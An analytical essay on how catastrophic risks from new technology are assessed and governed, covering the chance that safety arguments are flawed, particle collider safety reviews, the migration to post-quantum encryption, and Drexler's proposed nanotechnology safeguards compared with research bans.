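Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at 1 in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 1 in 10,000. Then:

P(X) ≈ (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

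That is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the figure in the report. The numbers are invented, but changing them shows which improvements matter.

| Claimed risk | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
| Zero | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 900 million |
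| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Lowering an argument's estimate of the risk, even to zero, barely helps, because nearly all the danger comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Checking the argument more thoroughly helps a great deal, as does finding evidence that the disaster is unlikely even if the argument fails.

A second argument can provide the necessary check, unless a common-cause failure undermines both, as when they rely on the same faulty measurement. The same problem affects the tiny accident probabilities that engineers calculate for reactors.

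One weakness of the formula is that someone has to guess how often such arguments are flawed and how great the risk would be if this one were. Anyone who picks large enough numbers can make any activity look reckless. The estimate of that risk should therefore take into account what else people know. A flawed proof that baking bread cannot ignite the atmosphere would be no reason to stop baking, since people have baked bread for thousands of years without igniting it.

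Bethe's 1946 article used similar evidence about bombs. The common elements in air and water are also present in stars, at around 20 million degrees, and do not react explosively there. Bethe treated this as supplementary evidence, because physicists knew the temperatures inside stars only from theory.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

Physicists later relied on the same kind of evidence to show that particle colliders were safe. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York commissioned a review of three possible disasters before opening its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). The collisions might create a black hole, tip empty space into a more stable state, or make a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. The review found no danger, and neither did one that CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, published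 in 2008 for its more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC).

Part of the argument that particle colliders were safe was theoretical. For example, most physicists expect a microscopic black hole to evaporate almost at once. But nobody has seen this happen, and the worry was that new physics might appear in the colliders.

The cosmic-ray argument avoids much of this difficulty. Fast particles from space constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars. When a particle of energy E hits a stationary particle of mass m, the energy available in the collision is approximately:

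√(2 E m c²)

A proton from space needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match the LHC's design collision energy of 14 trillion electronvolts. Detectors have recorded cosmic rays above 10²⁰ electronvolts, which can produce collisions about thirty times as energetic as the LHC's. Such collisions have occurred naturally for billions of years, so anything they can create has already appeared many times. This argument relies on relativity and a count of cosmic rays, so it doesn't require a correct theory of black holes.

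The safety argument from cosmic rays is incomplete. A collider smashes two beams together head-on, so some of the products may be almost at rest, whereas cosmic rays hit stationary targets and their products keep moving. A harmful object might therefore pass straight through the Earth after a natural collision but stay behind after an artificial one. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered this objection for black holes by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop such objects and have survived for very long periods. Their answer reintroduces some theory, because it requires calculating how a black hole would slow down and grow inside a star.

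The type of particle matters as well. RHIC collides heavy nuclei such as gold, while cosmic rays that reach the Earth mostly hit light nuclei in the air. The RHIC reviewers therefore considered cosmic rays hitting the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield the heavier nuclei in its surface.

The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, since nobody would be here to discuss it if the planet had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom dealt with this in 2005 by considering when the Earth formed. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster reached them. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests such disasters are rare.

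*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, although Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. When the calculated risk is that small, nearly all the remaining danger comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. The cosmic-ray evidence is more useful than lowering the estimate by another forty orders of magnitude, because it reduces the risk that would remain if the theory failed.

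### Who could have stopped

Compton told Buck that he would have stopped the bomb project if the odds had been too high. But according to Bethe, Compton never saw his calculations or Konopinski's better ones. If both men remembered correctly, Compton had not seen the evidence he needed to make that decision. Bethe named only himself and Konopinski as having done the calculations. Both worked on the project, and Teller, who had first raised the question, gave Konopinski the job. Secrecy kept almost everyone else from checking, and LA-602 remained classified until the 1970s.

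In 1946 the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman worried that a planned underwater test might ignite the sea. He admitted that he was no nuclear physicist, but he thought the case for running even a slight risk of such a disaster was very weak. His letter reached General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, though it is unclear whether it changed anything. Bethe's public article appeared that same month. He argued that existing bombs were safe by enormous margins, but said that any improved bomb would need a new, detailed check before it was tested. He also thought that failing to bring the bomb under international control was a far greater danger to the world.

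The Oak Ridge measurements were a better check than another calculation by the same group, because they could have contradicted the original one. Wiescher and Langanke add that, for security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the data mattered. In 1975 an outsider, the radiation physics professor Horace Dudley, revived the three-in-a-million figure and warned that a bomb could still ignite the air or sea. His physics was poor, but his warning led a government official to ask Livermore to respond, and its simulations were much more thorough than anything available in 1946. The review was hardly independent, though, because Livermore also designed nuclear weapons.

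At Bravo, the people who received the fallout had no say in the test and no means of checking the predicted yield.

The collider laboratories were more open. They published their safety reviews, so any physicist could look for mistakes, and a committee of outside scientists examined CERN's review. But the laboratories chose their own reviewers. Most of CERN's reviewers were its own physicists, and at least one of the RHIC reviewers was preparing an experiment on the machine. The laboratories and the governments that paid for them could have stopped the projects. Opponents had to go to court and ask judges to weigh arguments about black holes and strangelets, and no court stopped either machine.

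## Preparing a defence before the threat exists: quantum computers and encryption

Physicists had three years before the first atomic test to find out whether a bomb could ignite the air. Cryptographers have had much longer to prepare for quantum computers. In 1994, a mathematician showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the kind of encryption the internet came to depend on, and nobody has yet built one that large.

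### What Shor proved

Public-key encryption lets people who have never met exchange secrets. The recipient publishes a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a private key, which decrypts it. In RSA, one of the most widely used schemes, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. A computer can multiply the primes almost instantly, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from a 2,048-bit product (about 617 decimal digits) in any reasonable time.

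Peter Shor's *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* gave a method that would let a quantum computer find the prime factors of a large number quickly. Shor first presented it at a conference in November 1994. The number of steps grows only as a power of the number of digits, so longer keys would add little protection. The paper also covers discrete logarithms, the problem behind the other main public-key schemes.

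The method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the period is 4. Half the period is 2, and 7 squared is 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5. Some starting numbers fail, so the user may have to try another.

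For a number with hundreds of digits, the period is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, so a set of qubits can hold a combination of a huge number of powers. Reading the qubits immediately would give one of these powers at random. Before reading them, Shor's method makes the possibilities interfere, as overlapping waves do, so that results inconsistent with the period largely cancel out.

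At the time, Shor wrote, "nobody knows how to build a quantum computer", though the laws of quantum mechanics seemed to allow one. He warned that the surroundings would disturb the qubits, and that this would get harder to prevent as machines grew. In 1995 and 1996, theorists answered much of this worry by showing that a group of unreliable physical qubits can act as one reliable logical qubit, provided the physical error rate is below a certain threshold (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*). Like the early rocket engineers, cryptographers then knew what a quantum computer could do but not when anyone would build one.

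### How large the machine would have to be

Later analysts estimated how many physical qubits it would take to break a 2,048-bit RSA key. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) lists a 2009 estimate by Van Meter and colleagues of 6.5 billion qubits running for 410 days. Gidney and Ekerå's own estimate was 20 million qubits running for eight hours. They assumed that one operation in a thousand goes wrong, that a round of error correction takes a millionth of a second, and that each qubit connects only to its neighbours on a flat grid. They called the results ballpark figures that could help people decide when to require a change of encryption.

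Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, kept the same hardware assumptions and cut the number of qubits by a factor of 20. Much of the reduction came from approximate arithmetic, which needs fewer logical qubits, and from a denser way to store the idle ones. His design uses 1,280 idle logical qubits, each made of 430 physical ones, and 257 for active data and computing, each made of 1,352. The total is 897,864 physical qubits. He rounded this up to a million, and the running time from 4.96 days to a week, to leave a margin.

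Gidney saw no way to achieve another tenfold reduction under the same assumptions, but within a year other researchers had done so by changing those assumptions. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) allows connections between more distant qubits, which makes denser error correction possible. Cain and colleagues considered a machine that holds atoms in laser beams and moves them around. It could attack RSA with as few as 11,000 qubits, but the attack would take years. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the French company Alice & Bob, based their estimate in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* on the company's own type of qubit. Its design makes accidental flips between 0 and 1, one of the two basic kinds of error, extremely rare.

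| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Main hardware assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Connections only between neighbours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Longer connections |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | About 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms, with faster error correction than in recent experiments |
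| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Qubits that go about a century without a flip |

The fall between 2019 and 2025 is the most convincing part of this trend, because the hardware assumptions stayed the same. The 2026 estimates save qubits partly by assuming better hardware. Nobody has measured a qubit that lasts close to a century without flipping. If the time between flips were an hour, Pappalardo and colleagues think the attack would need about 45,000 qubits. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) also warns that a control system may need 30 to 100 milliseconds to identify errors in the denser codes, which would slow the attack considerably.

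Each estimate is an upper limit on the number of qubits an attacker needs, provided its hardware assumptions hold. A better method would lower that number, and an attacker may have one that nobody has published.

Existing quantum computers are still far too small to break today's encryption. Cain and colleagues report error-corrected operations on up to 500 atoms, and an array of 6,100 trapped atoms that has not yet been used for computation. Quantinuum (2026) announced in October that its Helios computer had stored logical qubits with about five errors per million rounds of error correction, a hundred times fewer than the best published result on other types of hardware. Hughes (2026) reported this in *'A new record in quantum error correction'* as a sign that useful machines may need far fewer qubits than people had thought.

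Gidney's attack requires an error rate of about one in 10¹⁵ rounds, five billion times lower than Helios achieved. Errors on Helios fell by a factor of 12 with each increase in the size of the code, so nine more increases would close the gap if that factor held. The factor may not hold during a computation. According to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026), the record is for memory only, and a simple operation between two logical qubits went wrong roughly ten times as often. Gidney's attack also needs more than 1,500 logical qubits, and each logical qubit on Helios used up to 37 of the machine's 98 physical qubits.

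Publishing better attacks creates an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 qubits could break the elliptic-curve cryptography behind Bitcoin in minutes. The team, mostly from Google, withheld the circuits (the exact sequences of operations) and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that the circuits exist without seeing them. One of the circuits used 1,450 logical qubits and up to 70 million of the most resource-intensive operations. About seven months later, Pappalardo and colleagues openly described a circuit with 1,462 logical qubits and about 58 million such operations. Withholding the circuits therefore probably gained defenders only a few months, but the proof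 gave them an early figure they could trust.

### Designing the replacement

A replacement for RSA must run on ordinary computers and depend on a problem that even a quantum computer cannot solve. In the leading designs, the private key is a list of numbers. The public key is a large set of equations involving those numbers, with small random errors added to the answers. Anyone could solve the equations with school algebra if the errors were not there, but nobody knows an efficient method for solving them with the errors, even on a quantum computer.

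Nobody has proved that no such method exists, since a proof would have to cover every possible algorithm. Cryptographers therefore rely on the weaker evidence that many capable people have tried and failed to break a scheme.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out to gather that evidence. It began searching for new standards in 2016, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Trump sets US agencies a deadline for post-quantum migration*. It invited designs from around the world, published them and encouraged everyone to attack them.

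In 2022, two researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium broke SIKE, a candidate for post-quantum encryption, in 62 minutes on an ordinary computer, according to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* Their attack used a theorem from 1997 that SIKE's designers had not connected with their scheme. Longer keys would not have saved SIKE, because the attack worked quickly on those too.

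SIKE's failure is a reason to be cautious about the designs that survived. Experts had studied the idea behind it for about a decade, yet even existing computers could break it. But the open competition exposed the flaw before any government required people to use SIKE, whereas outsiders had no chance to check the Manhattan Project's calculations.

NIST published its first three standards in August 2024. Two use noisy equations of the kind described above. The third, for digital signatures, relies on hash functions, which cryptographers have used for decades to scramble data irreversibly. This variety makes it less likely that a single mathematical discovery would break all three.

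Users can protect themselves further by combining old and new encryption, so that an attacker has to break both. Pappalardo and colleagues recommend such hybrids during the transition. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration* describes another precaution, "crypto-agility", in which programs use encryption through an intermediate layer. Engineers can then replace a broken algorithm without rewriting every program, which is the kind of flexibility Collingridge recommended.

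### How early to start

New encryption protects only the messages that people send after they adopt it. An eavesdropper can record today's messages and read them once a large enough quantum computer exists, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the resulting deadline as an inequality. Data are exposed if:

x + y > z

Here x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years migration will take, and z is the number of years until the machine arrives.

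Suppose that data must stay secret for 10 years (x), migration takes 7 (y) and the quantum computer arrives in 12 (z). Then x + y is 17, which exceeds z by 5. A message sent today is safe because it stops being sensitive in year 10. But a message sent in year 7, just before migration ends, must stay secret until year 17, and an eavesdropper who kept a copy can read it from year 12, five years too early. Everything sent under the old encryption after year 2 is exposed for part of the time it must stay secret. To avoid this, the organisation would have to finish migrating within two years.

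Replacing digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message or a piece of software, is generally less urgent than replacing encryption. An attacker gains little by recording signatures in advance, so organisations mainly need to replace them before a quantum computer can forge them.

Estimates of the machine's size do not determine z, which depends on money and engineering progress. Quantinuum hopes to have a fully error-corrected computer by 2029, but a company's target is weak evidence, and such a computer might not be large enough to break RSA. Gidney supports the dates in a NIST draft, which would discourage vulnerable encryption after 2030 and forbid it after 2035. He does not expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he does not want security to depend on slow progress. His caution is sensible because nobody can take back a message that an eavesdropper has already copied.

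### Getting everyone to switch

A fairly small number of specialists could design the new encryption, but getting it into use required policy. Two computers can communicate securely only if both support the same method, so somebody had to choose a standard. Many organisations also had little immediate reason to pay for protection against a machine that did not exist.

In May 2022 the Biden administration set a broad goal of moving federal systems to new encryption by 2035, according to FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*. President Trump set earlier deadlines for the most important systems in an executive order of 22 June 2026. By the end of 2030, agencies must change how these systems agree on secret keys, and by the end of 2031, how they sign data. Two days after the order, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to submit plans within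 120 days and migrate their remaining systems by 2035. MeriTalk's *OMB Issues Marching Orders to Agencies for PQC Migration* adds that agencies should prioritise replacing or retiring systems that cannot use the new encryption. The guidance excludes national security systems.

Techzine reports that the order also requires procurement officials to propose a rule making federal suppliers meet NIST's standards by the end of 2030, which would extend the policy to many private companies. The European Union also wants critical infrastructure to switch by 2030. Australia has given organisations the same target, according to ScienceAlert's *Quantum Computers Could Break Encryption Far Sooner Than We Realized*.

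These deadlines look less comfortable under Mosca's inequality. If a system switches at the end of 2035 and its data must stay secret for ten years, the data are safe only if no quantum computer can break the old encryption before the end of 2045. For the priority systems that switch in 2030, the equivalent date is 2040. Yet MeriTalk reports that the budget office thinks current encryption could become vulnerable within a decade. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the Department of Energy, told FedScoop that the 2031 deadline was far too late.

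Progress so far is uneven. Babbush and colleagues report that the new encryption already protects internet traffic and that a few blockchains use it exclusively. Federal agencies are to spend 2026 and 2027 mostly on planning and on listing the encryption they use. Their plans were due on 22 October 2026. Five days later, Dille (2026) reported in *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards* that NIST had published guidance to help organisations write such plans.

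Thirty years passed between Shor's discovery and the first standards, and full migration in the United States may take another eleven. Defenders have had this much time only because quantum computers capable of breaking encryption have proved so hard to build. They also had other advantages. Shor had identified exactly which mathematical problems were vulnerable, so they knew what to replace. Most systems need new software, which costs far less than new buildings or machinery. And an organisation that switches protects its own data even if its rivals do nothing, so nobody had to negotiate a treaty or verify compliance.

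Bitcoin lacks some of these advantages. Its users share one set of rules and must broadly agree before changing them. Even if they agree, owners who have lost their private keys cannot move their coins to safety. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins are both vulnerable and dormant, some of them for this reason. They suggest that governments could license people to recover such coins, much as salvagers recover sunken treasure, while encouraging Bitcoin's users to make the coins permanently unusable before a thief can take them.

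## Molecular nanotechnology: designed safeguards compared with bans

Organisations can switch to new encryption one at a time, but a microscopic machine that copied itself in the open would endanger everyone, even if only one careless or hostile builder released it. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), written before anyone knew how to build such machines, Drexler considered designs that might contain the danger and then policies that might stop it. This makes the book an early direct comparison of the two approaches. He put most of his trust in the designs, but his plan also needed a good deal of policy.

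### How one machine becomes billions

Drexler imagined "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that would build things by positioning atoms. An assembler with fuel, raw materials and the instructions for another assembler could copy itself. Living cells already copy themselves with molecular machinery, so he saw no law of nature against it.

He estimated that a self-copying machine, or replicator, would need fewer than 150 million atoms, and assumed a billion to leave a margin. Because some enzymes process almost a million molecules a second, he assumed the machine could place a million atoms a second. It would then copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as fast as a bacterium in good conditions.

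If only the original machine made copies, there would be 36 of them after ten hours. But each copy also makes copies, so the population doubles 36 times:

2³⁶ ≈ 68.7 billion

The replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day. With enough chemicals, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but their bottle would run out long before then.

The result doesn't depend much on the machine's speed. If copying took ten times as long, the replicators would need about a week to reach a ton instead of 18 hours. It depends much more on whether they can find raw materials and energy outside the bottle. Drexler's worst case, which became known as the "grey goo" problem, was a tough artificial "bacterium" that could eat almost anything, spread on the wind like pollen and reduce living things to dust in days.

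The doubling calculation also leaves out heat. Robert Freitas included it in a 2000 paper on how fast replicators could consume the living world. He assumed replicators would use about 100 megajoules of energy for each kilogram they converted. Those that spread slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would then take about 20 months to finish. Faster ones would give off more heat, which would make them easier to detect.

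A rough calculation shows why a few days is implausible. The world's living things contain about a trillion tonnes of dry matter. At Freitas's figure, converting all of it in two days would release heat about five times as fast as the Earth absorbs sunlight. This heat might well destroy the replicators before they finished, although they could kill many people first.

Twenty months' warning is useful only if someone is watching for the machines and has a way to stop them. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas concluded that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

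### Safeguards against accidents and theft

Drexler thought accidents would be fairly easy to prevent. Simple replicators would have no intelligence, so their makers could keep them behind several walls or in a laboratory in space. The makers could also leave out the abilities a replicator would need to survive elsewhere.

Designers could give a replicator a counter that limits how many times it can replicate. If each line of descent stopped after 20 generations, one machine could leave only about a million descendants. At a billion carbon atoms each, these would weigh about 20 billionths of a gram in total. Designers could also make replicators depend on a "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so that any that escaped would starve. Biologists had already disabled some laboratory bacteria in a similar way.

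Copying errors could defeat both safeguards, and a replicator that lost its counter would soon outnumber the others. Drexler proposed storing several copies of each machine's instructions, so that the machine could compare them and correct any that had changed. He also pointed out that random changes make most computer programs stop working. A replicator that ran on such a program would therefore be unlikely to evolve.

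Theft was harder to prevent, because the designer would face intelligent opponents. One of Drexler's solutions was the limited assembler, which could make houses, cars or toothbrushes but not weapons or dangerous replicators. Nobody could reprogram it without special tools. If people could get what they wanted from safe machines, they would have less reason to steal or build an unrestricted one.

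Scientists would still need unrestricted assemblers for research, so Drexler designed a sealed laboratory the size of a thumb. The user would control the assembler from a computer outside and watch the results on a screen, but nothing the assembler built could leave. If anyone tried to cut the laboratory open, sensors would set off a charge that destroyed the contents, and a diamond shell would contain the explosion.

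The sealed laboratory contains the machines but lets information out, a weakness that Drexler's description does not address. Someone could design and test a dangerous replicator inside it, then keep the plans until an unrestricted assembler became available. Drexler increased this information hazard by suggesting that engineers, hackers and hobbyists should compete to build threats and defences in these laboratories.

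### The bridge and its cables

Drexler used a bridge to explain why he thought engineers could make safeguards extremely reliable. In his example, the bridge needs five cables to stand. Each cable breaks about once a year at an unpredictable time, and a crew takes a day to replace it. With exactly five cables, the bridge falls at the first break, after about ten weeks on average.

If the bridge has a sixth cable, it falls only when a second cable breaks during the day of repairs. The six cables break about six times a year between them. Each time, the chance that one of the remaining five breaks within a day is about 5/365. The expected number of collapses per year is therefore:

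6 × 5/365 ≈ 0.082

That is one collapse about every 12 years, which Drexler gives as about ten. For ten cables he gives more than ten million years, a figure he kept in the 2006 reissue, *Engines of Creation 2.0*. The same method gives about five billion years, so his figure is much too low.

These enormous lifetimes depend on the cables failing independently. Suppose they also share a flaw, such as a bad batch of steel, that makes them all fail together about once a century.

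| Cables (five needed) | Average life if cables fail independently | Average life with the shared flaw as well |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 years | 11 years |
| 7 | 1,300 years | 93 years |
| 8 | 170,000 years | 100 years |
| 10 | 5 billion years | 100 years |
| 15 | More than 10²¹ years | 100 years |

After the seventh cable, adding more is almost a waste of money. The only way to make the bridge last much longer is to find the shared flaw or build a second bridge that doesn't have it.

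Drexler wrote that a dozen spare parts are useless if they have the same fatal design error, and recommended combining different designs. For example, he would link two islands reliably by building two bridges of different types, well apart, and adding a tunnel, a ferry and a pair of airports.

The safeguards inside a replicator can also fail together. A hostile engineer could leave out the counter, the artificial vitamin and the error-checker, and an honest engineer could get all three wrong by relying on the same faulty simulation. The safeguards make accidents less likely among people who use them, but do little to stop anyone who chooses to omit them.

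### Active shields

Drexler proposed "active shields" to defend against other people's replicators. These would be automated defences, perhaps including nanomachines that hunted dangerous replicators the way white blood cells hunt germs. Engineers would develop them by staging small-scale arms races in sealed laboratories, then test the promising ones in Earthlike environments in space.

He could not describe a working shield in any detail but argued that one should be possible, since cells defend themselves against viruses, bodies against bacteria and societies against criminals. In each case the two sides have similar abilities, and the defender has the advantage of prepared positions and stockpiled resources. He admitted that such defences had often failed.

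This argument is weaker than the one for rockets. Gravity does not adapt to a rocket's design, whereas a shield has to beat every attack that a clever opponent might invent. The examples from biology also come only from species that survived, not from those that disease wiped out. Even in a surviving species, the immune system can kill or fail to save many members, and few people would accept that standard for a shield around the Earth.

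Drexler expected artificial intelligence to help the defenders. If automated systems could design things a million times faster than people, a year's lead would give the defenders the equivalent of a million years of engineering. But he was forecasting another technology that nobody had built, and he assumed that the defenders would get it first.

### Drexler's case against a ban

Designed safeguards would take time to develop, so Drexler also considered whether people could stop the research. He admitted that claims about politics were less certain than claims about technology.

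Drexler expected that if some researchers refused to do dangerous work, others would do it instead. Campaigners could seek bans in their own countries, but they would succeed only where the public had power, so a successful campaign could leave a more repressive state in the lead. Drexler thought this would be worse than unilateral nuclear disarmament. Nuclear weapons can destroy a country but are not much use for governing one, so the population can still resist an occupier. But a state with replicators and advanced AI could control or exterminate people who resisted.

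He found a worldwide ban more promising, but thought it would fail for two reasons. Governments would struggle to agree on what to ban, because ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each with medical or commercial benefits. They would also struggle to check compliance. Nuclear inspectors can look for reactors and other large equipment, but dangerous replicators would be microscopic and might be developed in a basement.

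A powerful country could try to impose a ban by force, but it would have to conquer nuclear-armed rivals. It would then have to monitor the whole world forever and resist using the technology itself. If someone still built a replicator in secret, nobody would have developed a shield against it.

Drexler also rejected racing ahead in secret, because the democracies could not hide such a large project and the Soviet Union might attack while it still could. He did not think a balance of power would last, either. Countries had fallen a few years behind in weapons technology without disaster, but he feared that a one-day delay with replicators could be fatal.

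He was more hopeful about developing the technology jointly with the Soviet Union. Inspectors enforcing an arms-control treaty would need constant access to each side's laboratories, so cooperation would require hardly more trust than a treaty. The two countries had already flown a space mission together. He wanted any joint project to produce shields, because equal strength would not make the two countries safe if each could still destroy the other by striking first.

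Drexler's final plan combined parts of most of these options. The democracies would keep their lead, delay the most dangerous work and use the time to build active shields. They would be as open as possible, avoid threatening other governments and invite the Soviet Union to take part. Activists could still help by pushing for particular delays rather than a complete halt.

### How much of the plan is policy

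Some safeguards cannot be ready before the danger arrives. Drexler expected dangerous replicators to be far simpler to design than the systems that could stop them, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. Building those systems would also require assemblers, and by the time assemblers existed, somebody could already build a dangerous replicator. Until the defences were ready, people would have to rely on policy, in the form of secrecy, guarded laboratories and restrictions on who could use the machines.

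The plan also depends on who develops the technology first. For simplicity, Drexler asked readers to pretend they could make policy for the leading power, and described them as "the good guys, attempting to be wise". In reality, someone would have to make that power trustworthy and keep it so. Drexler devoted much of his twelfth chapter to this problem. He wanted checks and balances, public scrutiny and protection for free speech on technical matters. In the next chapter, he proposed a "fact forum", a public procedure with a referee and cross-examination, to settle questions such as whether a particular shield was safe.

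His objection to a ban also applies to his own plan. If nobody can tell what a hidden laboratory is doing, the democracies cannot be sure that they are still ahead, or that a delay affects their rivals as much as it affects them. I think this is the most serious problem with his comparison, because he judged the ban by whether it could work against cheats, but assumed in his own plan that the leader could stay ahead of them.

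He did have one good reason to treat shields differently. Inspectors can examine a machine that its owner shows them much more easily than they can prove that nobody has hidden one. His proposal for automated defences against nuclear missiles suggested that other countries could inspect the key designs, components and production steps.

A balance of power is hopeless if one day's delay is fatal, but it might last if the technology improves gradually over decades, as Hanson expects. Gradual improvement would also give governments more time to agree on rules.

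### Joy's call to give up the research

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine for "relinquishment", by which he meant giving up some research altogether. He worried mainly about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, because small groups could use them to make things that copied themselves.

Joy knew about active shields and thought they would be dangerous too. He feared that a shield might attack the living world it was supposed to protect, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body. Later that year he responded to Freitas's proposals by calling such a shield "outlandishly dangerous", according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. The objection is serious because an effective shield would have to be everywhere, act quickly and destroy things without waiting for permission, so a mistake in its design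 could do enormous harm.

Joy was not opposed to technology. *The Invisible Future* points out that Albert Einstein and Robert Oppenheimer were among those who warned about nuclear technology, although people who raise alarms are easily dismissed as Luddites.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues that relinquishment would make the world more dangerous, because some people would ignore it and it would mainly slow down the responsible groups that might otherwise develop defences. The book accepts that a completely effective ban might work in theory, but argues that no one could stop every group forever.

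The book supports this with an example from the law professor Glenn Reynolds. He writes that Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, with the result that German missiles later hit London "rather than the other way around". The example is weak because a ban on private experiments cannot explain why the British government did not build missiles itself in the following seventy years.

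The general argument is better than the example, but it depends on defenders being able to turn extra research into a working shield. If attack stays much easier than defence, more research could help attackers more than defenders. Joy seems to have moved towards the other side. In late 2003 he said that these technologies would not stop themselves, and that people should "give the good guys a head start".

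### Smalley's objection

The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that the replicators Joy feared could not work. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he wrote that a machine would need many tiny "fingers" to control every atom involved in a chemical reaction. He argued that the fingers would not all fit and that the atoms would stick to them.

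Drexler replied in open letters, which *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003 with Smalley's responses. He said he had never proposed such fingers and that enzymes and ribosomes (the machines in cells that make proteins) already build molecules without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can make only a limited range of materials. He also accused Drexler of frightening children with stories about self-replicating robots.

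Drexler was right that an argument against fingers does not rule out a machine without them. But enzymes do not show that a machine could build the stiff, diamond-like parts his designs needed. In 2006 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, concluded that properties such as error rates and speed "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and called for experiments. Drexler welcomed the report as a competent judgement after 20 years. The report is a fair reason to keep investigating, but it does not confirm that his machines would work.

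The dispute also shows that an early warning can harm the person who gives it. Drexler says researchers working on fine particles and coatings dismissed his whole programme as nonsense because they did not want the public to associate them with ravenous robots. By his account, the organisers of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a large American research programme, invited no speakers on molecular manufacturing and spent nothing on it. He blames a misreading of his book. That is only partly fair, because the book discussed harmless replicators but also described artificial bacteria destroying life on Earth in days.

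### A narrower ban

By then Drexler no longer thought that anyone needed to build free-living replicators. His 1992 book *Nanosystems* had described a roughly desktop-sized factory with molecular machines fixed inside it. He wrote in the 2006 letter that this would be much simpler and more efficient than a swarm of tiny self-copying machines.

Phoenix and Drexler argued in a 2004 paper that nanofactories can be designed to be safe. A factory can make parts for another factory without being able to move around, feed on natural materials or mutate. If someone removed one of its tiny fabricators, the fabricator would stop working. In a related approach, called the broadcast architecture, an outside computer sends instructions to many small machines, none of which stores enough information to copy itself. The machines stop when the signal stops.

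The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, where Phoenix worked, listed what a grey-goo machine would need besides fabrication. It would have to move through the environment, protect itself with a shell, carry a complete set of plans and break down random chemicals into usable ones. Fitting all this into one tiny package would take a great deal of deliberate work, so the group concluded that molecular manufacturing carries "absolutely no risk" of producing grey goo by accident. That is too confident for a technology nobody has built, but the list does make an accident look much less likely than the 1986 book suggested.

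In 1986, Drexler objected to a ban partly because he could find no natural line between safe and dangerous research. Once engineers had shown that factories could do the useful work, lawmakers could draw the line at machines that feed and copy themselves in the wild. Freitas's 2000 paper proposed an immediate international moratorium on building nonbiological machines of this kind, but exempted computer simulations, which people would need to prepare defences. Phoenix and Drexler agreed that governments should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine.

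*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares this with the way governments treat fireworks and explosives, where safe and dangerous versions exist together under different rules. Anyone can buy a highway flare, only licensed professionals can use some larger fireworks, and treaties restrict nuclear explosives.

People would also lose less under a narrow ban than under Joy's relinquishment. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought that grey goo had almost no commercial or military value. But it could still appeal to blackmailers, or to hobbyists like those who release computer viruses. Governments would have to look for secret work and keep defences ready, so Drexler's verification problem would remain.

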